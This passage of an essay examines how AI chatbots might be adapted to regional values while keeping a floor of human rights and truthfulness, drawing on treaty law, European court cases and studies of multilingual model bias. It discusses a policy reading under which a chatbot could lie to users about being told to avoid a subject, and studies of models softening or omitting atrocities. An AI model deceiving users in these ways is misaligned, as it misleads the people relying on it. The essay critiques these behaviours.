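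Zylberman (2017), in *The Indivisibility of Human Rights*, tries to avoid this problem by treating the connection between rights as normative. On this view, commitment to one human right entails commitment to the others, so a country that realises one right without another is not a counterexample. But the view depends on what commits a person to a right, and people who accept the same right for different reasons may disagree about that.

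Pablo Gilabert suggested a weaker definition, on which two rights are indivisible if each is highly useful to the other. Nickel, in *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, rejected this and required each right to be indispensable to the other. By that standard, it is hard to believe that the whole UDHR is indivisible, since Article 24 includes paid holidays and a country could surely abolish torture without them.

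More limited linkages are convincing, and the law already relies on them. The UN Human Rights Committee reasons that because states may never suspend the right to life, any trial that could end in a death sentence must meet the covenant's standards of fairness, even in an emergency. Detainees must also keep the right to have a court rule on their detention. By the same reasoning, a floor that protects people from torture should require a chatbot to tell a prisoner's family how to challenge the detention. Rawls allowed that full democratic rights may prove necessary to prevent violations of the basic ones, and Sen's finding about famines supports part of that claim.

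Nickel emphasises that rights can also conflict. Education and health care support each other but compete for public money, and measures against terrorism can violate privacy. Competition for money hardly affects a chatbot, since explaining one more right costs almost nothing, but conflicts between what rights require do affect it. A user who asks about religious family courts may need to hear about both freedom of religion and the equality of spouses, and adding rights to the list does not settle how the chatbot should reconcile them.

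### Wider agreement or wider protection

Linkage arguments can extend a minimal list to cover fair trials, subsistence and some freedom of speech. They support equality much less, because a country can feed and protect people while treating them unequally. Even Rawls's formal equality, which requires treating similar cases alike, would allow a law that requires every wife to get her husband's permission to work.

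In exchange for this loss, a short list often wins wider agreement, but length is only a rough guide to how much agreement a list will get. Freedom of religion is on the covenant's shortest list, yet some countries punish people for leaving their religion, and apostasy is one of the sensitive topics in the Qatari filter. Free primary education appears only on thick lists, but few governments object to it. A developer who wants agreement would do better to consider how widely each right is accepted than to rely on the length of the list.

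Equality in marriage is among the rights that governments dispute most. Algeria joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but declared that it interprets the article on spouses' equal rights as not impairing the foundations of its legal system. The Dutch Treaty Database records objections from the Netherlands and Portugal, which treated this declaration as an attempt to escape the obligation. If a thick list includes the article and a chatbot refuses requests on that basis, its refusals favor one side of the dispute. The chatbot need not take a side if the list only requires it to inform people. It can tell an Algerian woman what the article requires, what her government declared and why other states objected.

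The charge of imposition is thus much stronger against refusing requests than against providing information, which is a good reason to let the length of the list vary with the duty. A fairly short list, plus the rights convincingly linked to those on it, could govern most refusals. The duties not to deny rights and to inform people about them could cover the whole thick list. Developers would still have to check the model on each article, because models uphold some articles far less reliably than others.

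The men-only job advert fits this arrangement less easily. It harms women who are not part of the conversation, so informing the employer may do nothing for them. The chatbot could offer to write an advert open to everyone and explain why, but the employer can insist. If the chatbot's company then refuses, it imposes a norm on an employer who may be acting within local law, but if it complies, it helps shut women out of work in a country that may well have promised by treaty to stop this. Refusal seems better where the country has made that promise, since the employer's own government has accepted the norm. Where the government has made no such promise, or has made an exception to it, a universalist has to defend equality at work on its merits.

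## Designs that fix a core and let the rest vary

A developer who has settled on a list of rights still has to combine it with regional values in one chatbot. In most proposals, the system discards every answer that violates a fixed set of minimum standards, then picks the remaining answer that best suits the region. OpenAI's red lines fit this pattern, since customers may adjust much of the behavior that the red lines don't restrict. The proposals differ over what the minimum standards are, who sets them, and who chooses among the answers that meet them.

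### A constraint and a weighted sum

Suppose a developer can score each possible answer *y* on how well it fits local values, *L*(*y*), and how well it meets the floor, *F*(*y*). A *constraint* sets a minimum floor score, *t*. The system chooses the answer with the highest *L*(*y*) among those where *F*(*y*) ≥ *t*.

A *weighted sum* sets no minimum floor score. The system chooses the answer with the highest *L*(*y*) + *w* × *F*(*y*), where *w* is the weight on the floor score. Raising *w* makes the floor score count for more, but a good local fit can still make up for a poor floor score.

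In country B, the wife's husband can ask a court to stop her from working. The table lists four answers to her question, with invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Local fit | Floor | Sum, *w* = 1 | Sum, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good wife gives way | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| He could go to court, so ask a relative to talk to him first | 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| He could go to court, but you can contest it, and these treaties support you | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
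| The same information, with an argument that the custom is unjust | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

With equal weights, the sum picks "A good wife gives way". A constraint with a minimum of 5 excludes that answer and picks the advice to ask a relative. If the developer raises the minimum to 7, the chosen answer tells the wife about the treaties. At 9, it also gives her the argument against the custom, and at 10 no answer passes. At 4, the constraint picks the same answer as the sum, so a constraint gives no protection if its minimum is too low.

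Doubling the weight on the floor also gets her the answer about the treaties, but the same weight has to work for every question. On another question, the only answer that meets the minimum might score 1 for local fit and 8 for the floor, for a total of 17. An answer with scores of 10 and 4 would then win with 18. With whole-number scores, only a weight above 10 guarantees that no answer below the minimum ever beats one that meets it. At that weight, a single floor point outweighs any difference in local fit, so the wife would always get the argument against the custom. A constraint can guarantee the minimum and still let local values influence the answer.

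Constraints have faults too. A small scoring error near the threshold can change which answer the user sees, and the Qatari filter's scores, described earlier, often differed from those of its human raters. An answer also gains nothing by exceeding the minimum, so at a threshold of 5 the advice to ask a relative still ranks above the more informative answer about treaties. Each requirement also needs its own minimum, because if a developer averages truthfulness and equal treatment into one floor score, an accurate but demeaning answer might pass.

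Constraints also have a philosophical advantage over weighted sums. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out that using a weighted sum means assuming people can trade one value against another, which many philosophers deny. A developer who uses a constraint doesn't have to say how much cultural fit would compensate for a lost right, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

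Kazeev and Phan propose that the model refuse when no answer passes. Refusal meets all of their constraints because it asserts nothing false and breaks no law. This works if the floor contains only prohibitions, but if it also includes a duty to inform people of their rights, refusing to answer the wife's question breaches that duty.

The same problem arises if an operator also sets a minimum for local fit, which the Qatari filter allows. With minimums of 7 for the floor and 5 for local fit, all four answers fail, so the wife learns nothing about the treaties.

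### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect disagreement:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of a religion or a country.
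- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would present the wife with the options of obeying, compromising and taking the job. A steered one would advise her from a single tradition. If 70% of her country's people thought she should obey, a distributional chatbot would say so to about 70% of the women who asked. The distributional approach is a strange way to give advice, though it makes sense for a researcher simulating an opinion survey.

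The paper accepts that all three need limits. It proposes leaving unreasonable answers out of the window and possibly banning attempts to steer a model towards hate speech. It also suggests a test of reasonableness to stop a distributional model from repeating common but harmful opinions.

The difficulty is that Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as "reasonable" if there is suggestive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Where most people believe that wives should obey their husbands, advising a wife to obey therefore counts as reasonable. The definition allows extra restrictions imposed from above, such as for safety, but any minimum standard would have to come entirely from those restrictions. Sorensen and colleagues say that they are not trying to settle exactly whom or what a model should be aligned to.

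Later research has made more progress on building such models than on limiting them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model trained to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate community models and another model to merge their answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers state whether success is judged by everyone, a country or a subgroup. On the wife's question, a chatbot could score well with her country as a whole but badly with its women.

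### Tiers for personalised chatbots

If each user can adapt a chatbot, nobody has to decide what a whole country believes. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers for such personalisation. The law sets the outer limits, ruling out material such as incitement to genocide. Each company sets its own limits within the law, so one might allow "anti-woke" jokes or far-left views while another permits only centrist politics. Users control the rest, and no lower tier can override a higher one.

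This arrangement would protect the wife from her neighbours' opinions, since she could choose a different perspective, but it would protect her less well from her government. Kirk and colleagues mention international rights frameworks alongside national laws as sources of the outer limits, but do not explain which prevails when they conflict. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the proposal, calls the top tier "immutable" and adds that its contents depend on the jurisdiction. If a country banned material on women's rights, the ban could enter the top tier, which nobody at a lower tier may override.

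The earlier version also puts only restrictions in the top tier. Requirements, such as presenting several views on whether cannabis should be legal, belong to the second tier and are optional. A duty to inform people of their rights would therefore be up to each company.

That version also acknowledges that it does not fully specify which principles assign a restriction to one tier rather than another. The choice of principles matters in one of its examples, which suggests that models might express different political views within "the limits of liberal democratic values", excluding fascism. The same limit could exclude a sincere defence of absolute monarchy, so the governments most interested in localization would have reason to reject that limit.

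### Community profiles under shared rules

Mayer's *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) gives communities a larger role. Each community would write a machine-readable profile of its values, which could include rights and duties as well as preferences. Users would choose which profiles to activate and could use different ones at work and at home. Members who disagreed with their community's profile could copy it, change it and start their own community. All profiles would be subject to "meta-rules" that no community could alter.

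Profiles can contain firm rules, which let a community's own values constrain a company. In one of Mayer's examples, a community concerned with fair commerce requires that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. An AI that designs web pages for the community's members would have to follow this rule no matter how much money the company could make from a harder cancellation process.

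The main advantage over a national setting is that people can switch profiles. The wife could turn off her village's profile and use one written by a women's legal group. But that option won't help her much if her husband controls the phone or she has never heard of the alternative. Mayer acknowledges that profiles could harden into "value-silos" and that minorities within communities would need protection.

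The meta-rules would draw on universal human rights, existing laws and widely accepted ethical norms. These sources can conflict, for example when a law restricts a wife's right to work. They also go beyond any agreed minimum, because Mayer's examples of accepted norms include a commitment to ecological sustainability. Mayer wants broad democratic processes to establish the rules, and lists the politics of this as an unsolved problem. Nobody has tested the proposal in a working system.

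### Do floor requirements need an external benchmark?

Kazeev and Phan want models everywhere to meet the same minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which would not depend on anyone's vote. They would let models vary in surface matters, such as language, formality and dietary defaults, and on what they call legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation.

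Critics could call this floor a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from within a tradition, but argue that each requirement can be judged against something other than public opinion. They judge accuracy against reality, competence by results, honesty by whether a model's statements match its own internal estimates of what is true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally. A value belongs among the legitimate trade-offs if no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and a model can adopt either side without breaching the floor.

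This test works well for some purposes. A chatbot that wrongly denies that a country has joined a treaty fails it in every region. Accuracy, honesty and predictable rules also help people pursue almost any goal, so people with very different values have a reason to accept them.

Kazeev and Phan say that gender roles have no external benchmark. By their test, a model could adapt to local views of gender roles as long as it stayed accurate, honest, competent and lawful. Yet their case for a floor relies on practices such as caste segregation and wife-beating, which hundreds of millions of people accept in some form. They argue that a model should not endorse these practices even where they are popular.

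Their four requirements do not reliably rule this out. Suppose that a husband asks whether he may hit his wife for disobeying him:

- Accuracy rules out telling him that beatings do no harm. It does not settle whether he is entitled to inflict that harm.
- Competence depends on the user's goal, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off. If his goal is obedience, her injuries count against the advice only if someone has already decided that her welfare matters.
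- Honesty is no obstacle to a model trained to approve of beating, since it could describe both the practice and its own view of it truthfully.
- Lawfulness helps where the law forbids assault within marriage. Where a statute lets husbands "discipline" their wives, judges could apply it predictably to every couple. Kazeev and Phan say that their benchmark is independent of what any particular statute says.

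Caste segregation is a similar case. A requirement to be accurate rules out the claim that one caste is biologically inferior, because that claim is false. It doesn't rule out a preference for marrying or living only among one's own caste, because a preference isn't a factual claim, and acting on it may be legal.

The requirements handle the hitting of children better. About 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, according to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan cite. Most parents who hold this view presumably want their children to thrive, and the evidence of developmental harm shows that hitting them is a poor way to achieve this. The argument works because parent and child share a goal, whereas a husband who wants obedience shares no such goal with a wife who wants a job.

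Kazeev and Phan could close the gap by adding that everyone has an equal claim to safety and to a say in their own life. People can defend this moral commitment with the arguments from shared reasons, common dangers and dissent described earlier, but it has no external benchmark of the kind Kazeev and Phan want. They therefore have to add a list of rights to their floor or accept that the floor allows some of the practices that led them to propose it.

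### The margin of appreciation

Europe has combined a shared list of rights with national variation for half a century. The European Convention on Human Rights binds its member states, and people who have exhausted the remedies at home can complain to a court in Strasbourg. The court leaves states some room in how they apply a shared right, which is called the *margin of appreciation*.

The leading case involved Richard Handyside, who bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish work for readers aged about twelve to eighteen. Much of the book was accurate and useful, but English judges thought that parts of its section on sex would corrupt children. They convicted Handyside of an obscenity offence and ordered hundreds of copies destroyed. He could then publish only a censored edition, according to EachOther, a human rights website.

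In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Strasbourg court asked in turn whether the law provided for the restriction, whether the restriction had an aim that the Convention allows, such as protecting morals, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". The last test required a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons, and a response proportionate to the aim.

The margin mattered most at the last step. The court found no "uniform European conception of morals" and thought that national authorities could usually judge local needs better than international judges because they were closer to their own societies. It upheld the conviction. But it insisted that free expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and that it would have the final word on whether a restriction was compatible with the Convention.

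This resembles a constraint whose threshold depends on the right at stake. The court allows no margin on torture and a fairly wide one on public morals. A reviewer could put the same questions to a ministry that wants its chatbot to stay silent about the women's convention, asking what law requires the silence and what legitimate aim it serves. The reviewer could also ask whether a note explaining the government's objections to the treaty would serve that aim as well as silence, which the ministry would struggle to answer.

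### European consensus and the charge of relativism

The margin usually shrinks when most member states agree. EachOther gives the example of *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), which concerned Northern Ireland's law criminalizing sex between consenting men. Many people there supported the law, but most member states no longer thought such punishment necessary, and the court found a violation.

Much depends on how the judges frame the question. Handyside pointed out that translations of the schoolbook circulated freely in most member states. The court replied that each state could take its own view of what morals required. If it had looked for agreement on whether to ban this book rather than on morals in general, Handyside would have had a much better case.

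Critics say this approach makes rights depend on opinion. *The Illegitimacy of European Consensus* calls consensus, at least intuitively, "a relativist way of perceiving human rights", while accepting that universal rights must leave some room for culture. If a right becomes enforceable only once most governments respect it, a minority has to wait for enough governments to change.

*A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010) is better evidence for the critics than *Handyside*. The court accepted that most member states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did, but it gave weight to the moral views of the Irish people and rejected the complaints of two of the three women. It let the views of a national majority outweigh the practice of most member states, although protecting individuals from national majorities is a large part of the court's purpose.

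Tripkovic (2021), in *A New Philosophy for the Margin of Appreciation and European Consensus*, replies that the critics assume rights exist independently of what people do. On Tripkovic's view, human rights ultimately depend on social practices, and several values justify these rights. Judges who look at what states do are therefore examining part of the basis of rights. This is a reasonable defence of *Dudgeon*, where the practice of other states helped a minority. It is less convincing for the Irish case, where the court had to choose between two sets of practices and still needed a reason to prefer the national one.

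In the Irish cases, the court also noted that Irish women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion and get information about it at home. In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), it had already ruled that Ireland violated freedom of expression by banning counsellors from telling women about clinics abroad. Ireland therefore had wide room to restrict abortion but much less to restrict information about it. A floor for AI could likewise give countries more room to restrict a practice than to restrict what chatbots tell people about it.

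McGoldrick, in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation*, argues that the UN Human Rights Committee should adopt this doctrine, because the reasons for it apply equally to the civil and political covenant. The committee has declined to use it for free expression. Agreement on marriage or religion would be harder to find among the covenant's worldwide members than in Europe, so governments could claim a wide margin on many of the questions that regional chatbots answer differently.

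No AI company has a counterpart to the Strasbourg court. A state that relies on the margin of appreciation has to give reasons to judges it does not control, in a case the affected person can bring, whereas a company that sells a ministry a tuned chatbot usually answers to the ministry. Courts are also slow. Handyside lost his appeal in England in 1971 and waited five years for the Strasbourg ruling. Outside reviewers could not examine every answer a chatbot gives, but they could examine the instructions, filters and scoring guides behind the answers.

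### Putting a right into local terms

The margin concerns how far a state may depart from a common standard. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how a standard comes to mean something in a village or a city neighbourhood. Kennedy and Vargas Campos applied her idea of vernacularization to AI.

Merry's research on violence against women found that communities do this work with much help from intermediaries, such as activists, lawyers and charity workers, who know both the language of the UN and local ways of settling disputes. Some programmes copied a foreign model and changed little beyond the language. Others combined foreign and local approaches, such as the women's courts in parts of India, which are partly modelled on village councils but let women bring complaints about violence to other women.

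Merry also saw that activists win acceptance for a right more easily when they make it resemble what people already believe, but that the closer the resemblance, the less the right challenges anyone. This is the same trade-off as the one between local fit and the floor. A chatbot for country B could tell the wife about respected local women who worked, and suggest an elder who might speak to her husband. These suggestions raise local fit without lowering the floor score, provided that the chatbot also tells her she has a right to work and could contest her husband's case in court. If it mentions only the elder, it treats her work as something that depends on someone's goodwill rather than as her right.

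A general-purpose chatbot is poorly suited to do this alone. It may have been trained on the treaty and on descriptions of the village, but other people live with the consequences of its advice. Those people, such as the staff of a local women's refuge, could write sample answers and say which compromises they would accept.

### Which tier a question belongs to, and who decides

All of these designs assume that someone can sort questions into tiers. The wife's question could go into any of the three that Kazeev and Phan describe. A ministry might treat it as a surface matter of manners between spouses. A sociologist might see a trade-off between family and individual. A lawyer would say that it concerns equality, which a floor of human rights protects. The ministry could also support the husband's veto by quoting Kazeev and Phan, who write that career advice based on individualist assumptions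 is incompetent when the user is a collectivist.

Proponents of these designs accept that the boundaries are contestable. But drawing a boundary often decides the dispute before anyone asks a question. For example, the Qatari researchers counted gender roles among the norms to respect, so even a perfectly accurate filter would treat a defence of gender equality as a departure from the standard.

Sorting the parts of an answer would avoid some of these disputes. The floor would cover what the law says and which treaties the country has joined. How to address the wife and which examples to use would be surface matters. She would decide whether the job is worth a quarrel, and the chatbot could describe how people in her position have seen it. But the ministry may still want the chatbot to recommend obedience after giving her the facts, and people will disagree about whether a floor should forbid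 that.

Someone then has to rule on the disagreement. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But a challenge achieves little if nobody has to answer it, and the women whom a regional chatbot affects have no guaranteed seat on those bodies.

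They lack what Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls *procedural standing*, the ability to influence, contest or appeal decisions about a system and not merely to supply data for it. One of Mushkani's cases, a project on images of public spaces that worked with 30 community organisations for two years, illustrates the difference. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then compared thousands of pairs of images, and the researchers turned their judgments into training targets, mostly by majority vote. Raters favoured the trained model's images more often than the original model's. But many comparisons had ended in a neutral verdict, and a training method that needs a winner from each pair cannot learn from answers such as "neither" or "it depends".

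The same thing could happen to a regional chatbot even after extensive consultation. Thousands of women might rate answers about marriage under the heading "family harmony" without being able to object to the heading. To give them standing, a developer would have to publish the headings and thresholds, record dissent, and let someone other than the developer or the ministry order changes.

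## Truthfulness where law or politics disputes the facts

Truthfulness looks like an easier minimum standard to agree on than human rights, and it needs no treaty. A government that rejects equality in marriage can still agree that chatbots should not lie, and few governments would publicly say they want chatbots that do. But a government can distort what people learn without asking chatbots to lie, so the standard has to cover more than false statements.

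### Four local demands

Suppose that soldiers killed several hundred villagers during a civil war, and the government now wants a say in how chatbots describe it. It could make four different demands:

- *Change the tone.* The chatbot should use the customary words of respect for the dead and avoid gruesome detail.
- *Leave something out.* The chatbot must not name the officers.
- *Present a contested matter as settled.* Historians put the death toll anywhere from 300 to 900, and the chatbot must give 300 as the established figure.
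- *Assert a falsehood.* The chatbot must say that nobody died.

A change of tone is harmless unless it hides what happened, as "the sad events in the village" does by leaving out the killing. If the chatbot meets the demand to give 300 as the established figure, it claims a certainty that no historian has, even if 300 turns out to be right. It can often avoid this by saying that the official toll is 300 and that other estimates reach 900. If the law forbids mentioning the other estimates, the chatbot can still call 300 the official toll and say that the law keeps it from adding more.

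### Omission, false assertion and refusal

An honest speaker doesn't have to say everything. A doctor who says "I can't discuss another patient" deceives nobody, because the listener knows that information is being withheld and roughly what it concerns. But a false statement can still deceive people when it comes with a disclaimer. If a chatbot says "the law requires me to tell you that nobody died", users who understand the warning will ignore the claim, but others will believe something false.

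Kazeev and Phan make the same distinction between "mandated omission" and "compelled false assertion". They say developers should comply with an omission rule, but read it as narrowly as the law allows and flag each affected answer. Where a gag order forbids the flag, they say developers should publish a general description of that country's legal limits. This is weaker because users can't tell which answers the limits have affected.

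If a law requires a falsehood but permits silence, the model can decline to discuss the subject, which is an omission rather than a lie. If the law requires the model to speak, the developer has to obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favors the official story. A chatbot legally barred from naming the officers should still describe the massacre, since refusing the whole subject would withhold far more than the law requires. Complete refusal makes sense only when the law permits no honest partial answer.

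The same document has a less reassuring rule for cases where a model cannot answer without revealing a confidential instruction. The model should prefer refusing to misleading by omission, and misleading by omission to lying outright. But if the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential, the model should prefer even an outright lie to revealing it. Read literally, this would let a ministry's chatbot deny that it had been told to avoid a subject. OpenAI says that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. That gives the company grounds to act against the ministry, but it doesn't help a user who has already believed the denial.

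### The right to be forgotten

Democracies also order the omission of true information. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name, when searched, still brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The court held that people can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their names when the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, even if it is true and was published lawfully. The EU later wrote a right to erasure into its data protection law. Kazeev and Phan concede that this "right to be forgotten" mandates "strategic incompleteness", which they otherwise count as dishonest.

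A universalist therefore can't say that only authoritarian states ask for omissions. But the European rule is much narrower than a ban on discussing a massacre. The person concerned makes the request, someone weighs it against the public's interest in knowing, courts can review the decision, and the newspaper's own page can stay online. A government that wants its own crimes forgotten is asking for something closer to the opposite, because the public's interest in knowing about those crimes is strongest.

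The case also shows that telling users about an omission can do harm. Under OpenAI's promise to name the type of information omitted, a chatbot would have to say "I have left out information about this man's debts", which would defeat the ruling. Google avoided this by putting a general notice on European searches for most names, whether or not it had removed anything. A chatbot could do the same, but it still could not truthfully answer "No" if someone asked whether Costeja González had ever been in debt.

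### Disputed territory in maps and models

Mapmakers faced these demands long before chatbots did. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Google Maps showed a solid border between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine to users in Russia, a dashed one to users elsewhere, and none to users in Ukraine. Google Maps users in India see all of Kashmir inside India, while users abroad see dotted lines. Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map of India that differs from the official one.

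A dashed line on a map marks a border as disputed, whereas a solid line presents it as settled, which in Kashmir misrepresents who controls the ground. A user in Delhi cannot tell from the map that someone in London sees a different one.

Language models vary their answers in a similar way, even though no one orders them to. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) compiled a list of 251 disputed territories and asked models which country each belonged to, using 49 languages that included English and those of the claimants. For territories with a known controller, GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, but 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of rival claimants.

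The researchers then told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and the gap shrank (74.6% against 67.7%). When they told it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country, the gap grew (80.6% against 60.3%). But on territories with no clear controller, the peacekeeper instruction made GPT-4's answers less consistent across languages. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) also found that simple instructions to avoid bias had limited effect when models judged historical events of which countries give conflicting accounts.

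Li and colleagues required GPT-4 to always pick one country, which rules out the best answer to many of these questions. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, but later models' answers vary by language too. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested GPT-4o on the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. The model answered "PRC" in Chinese and "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese. When given English documents to read, it answered "Vietnam" in Chinese as well, although most of the documents took no side.

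Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5. On seven issues that divide countries with different languages, the models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favored Greece in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Most of these questions asked which side was "justified", so they tested judgements as well as facts. Across all the translated issues, DeepSeek changed its stance with the language on seven, GPT-5 on three and Grok-3-mini on one, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

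### OpenAI's rule in three cases

Three cases show how much OpenAI can settle with its rule that localization in its consumer products must not change the substance or balance of facts.

When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 about Crimea in Russian, it answered "Russia" and noted that other countries recognise the territory as Ukraine's. In Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and noted that the annexation was illegal. Both answers acknowledged the dispute, but the main answer changed with the language, and the rule forbids that shift in balance. A chatbot can avoid it by separating control, recognition and claims. In either language, it can say, in the same order, that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, that most states regard it as Ukrainian, and that both countries claim it.

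When a government denies a massacre, a good answer reports the denial alongside the evidence but doesn't substitute it for the evidence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. It calls for an account of the 1989 protests and massacre, and of China's censorship of the subject. It rules out refusing to answer, as well as giving a pleasant history of the square as the place where Mao's government declared the People's Republic in 1949 and where large crowds have gathered since. If a law banned the subject, the chatbot could say that it was leaving out a historical event for legal reasons. But the rule would not allow it to say that the killings never happened, in any tone, even if a law required it to.

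Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, despite evidence that it harms their development. Suppose a father in one of them asks a chatbot whether he should smack his son for disobedience, as his own father did. The chatbot can adapt its answer by starting from his wish to raise a respectful son, mentioning what local elders say about patience, and not calling his father cruel. It can also tell him that smacking is legal, but it must not omit the evidence of harm or describe it as one opinion among several. The father should have that evidence when he decides, though it doesn't settle by itself the moral question of whether parents have a right to smack.

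### True statements that mislead

Every sentence in the rejected history of Tiananmen Square could be true, and the history would then pass a claim-by-claim check.

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) measured how common this kind of distortion is. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each, and had five small and medium-sized models write about them in eleven formats. Other models then judged which account each text was closer to. On neutral requests, between 10.6% and 31.6% of the texts failed to match the factual account. Only 0.8–4.2% of those failures endorsed the revisionist story outright. Most either treated the two accounts as equally good, or softened or omitted the worst facts. For example, a text might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict".

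Results also varied by format, with models doing badly on social media posts, museum labels and commemorative speeches and well on fact-checks and textbook passages. The failure rate rose to 80.7–96.9% when the models were asked for the revisionist version. Some of those requests were for one-sided advocacy, which people may legitimately want. Still, such a model would probably comply if a ministry instructed it to tell the ministry's version of history.

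The choice of which facts to mention can mislead even when nobody wants to hide anything. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about 21 disputes over inventions and discoveries, and analysed 75,896 answers. The models named Alexander Popov as a claimant to the invention of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% in other languages. They named Alberto Santos-Dumont, Brazil's claimant to the airplane, in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers whatever the language.

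Only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as settled fact and left out every rival. Most answers therefore acknowledged that a dispute existed, but a Russian and an American would still come away with different ideas of which claimants mattered, without knowing that the language had made a difference. Naming two claimants in the question cut one-sided answers from 11.2% to 3.1%, but this helps only people who already heard of the rival.

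### Who sets the balance

Critics of universal floors can fairly ask who decides what counts as a balanced answer. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict, for example in a country where most people believe the official denial of a massacre despite the evidence against it. The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance matters, and a model that counted only local acceptance would reintroduce regional values in the name of objectivity.

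Researchers who measure bias have the same problem. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sources were in English or from Western scholarship, and that no professional historians took part. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and avoid phrases such as "province of China". Read literally, this rule would fail a model that accurately quoted Beijing's position. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and a legislator in Beijing could present a test with the opposite criteria as neutral.

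Ko's headline result is that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but by Ko's own figures only 12 got different verdicts in the two languages on at least one question. The other three scored the same in both languages but fell short of a perfect score.

Some standards are better than others, even though somebody always sets them. Some of Ko's questions, such as who the president of Taiwan is, have answers that a person in Beijing can check as easily as one in Taipei. "Is Taiwan a country?" is harder because it combines facts about who governs with a dispute about what makes a country. Separating the facts from the dispute, as with Crimea, leaves less for whoever sets the standard to decide. People who disagree about the truth can still check whether a chatbot tells Russians and Ukrainians the same thing.

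That check misses any slant that is the same everywhere. Two of the models Ko tested were perfectly consistent because they scored zero in both languages. The Wright brothers appear almost universally, which is also consistent, and no outside fact determines how much space Santos-Dumont deserves beside them. Guey and colleagues recommend that chatbots used for teaching and reference state openly that credit is disputed. A student in Texas would then learn about Santos-Dumont without asking in Portuguese.

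## What tests show about models and human rights across languages and cultures

A chatbot can give the same facts in every language but different moral judgments. For example, it might report in both Spanish and Chinese that the police are holding people without charge, but describe the policy as unacceptable in Spanish and as a reasonable precaution in Chinese. This could happen even if nobody asked the developer for a Chinese version with different values. Several research groups have looked for such unplanned differences.

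### Accepting limits on rights in eight languages

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* asked eleven models to judge invented government policies. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios, six for each of 24 articles of the UDHR. Each scenario described a mild or severe restriction of one right in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. In one, a government detains people without charge based on secret intelligence. The researchers translated the scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu with Google Translate, and asked each model whether the action was acceptable. GPT-4.1 then graded the one-paragraph answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), using English translations where necessary.

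Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 changed the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on a five-point scale. For a second set of scenarios, which drew on the European Convention on Human Rights, the researchers published averages in four languages: 2.85 in English, 3.00 in Romanian, 3.07 in Russian and 3.39 in Chinese. All eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English. Without GPT-3.5, an old model with an unusually large gap, the average difference falls from 0.54 to about 0.45. The typical effect was therefore about half a point, enough to move the average from slightly against the restrictions to slightly in favor.

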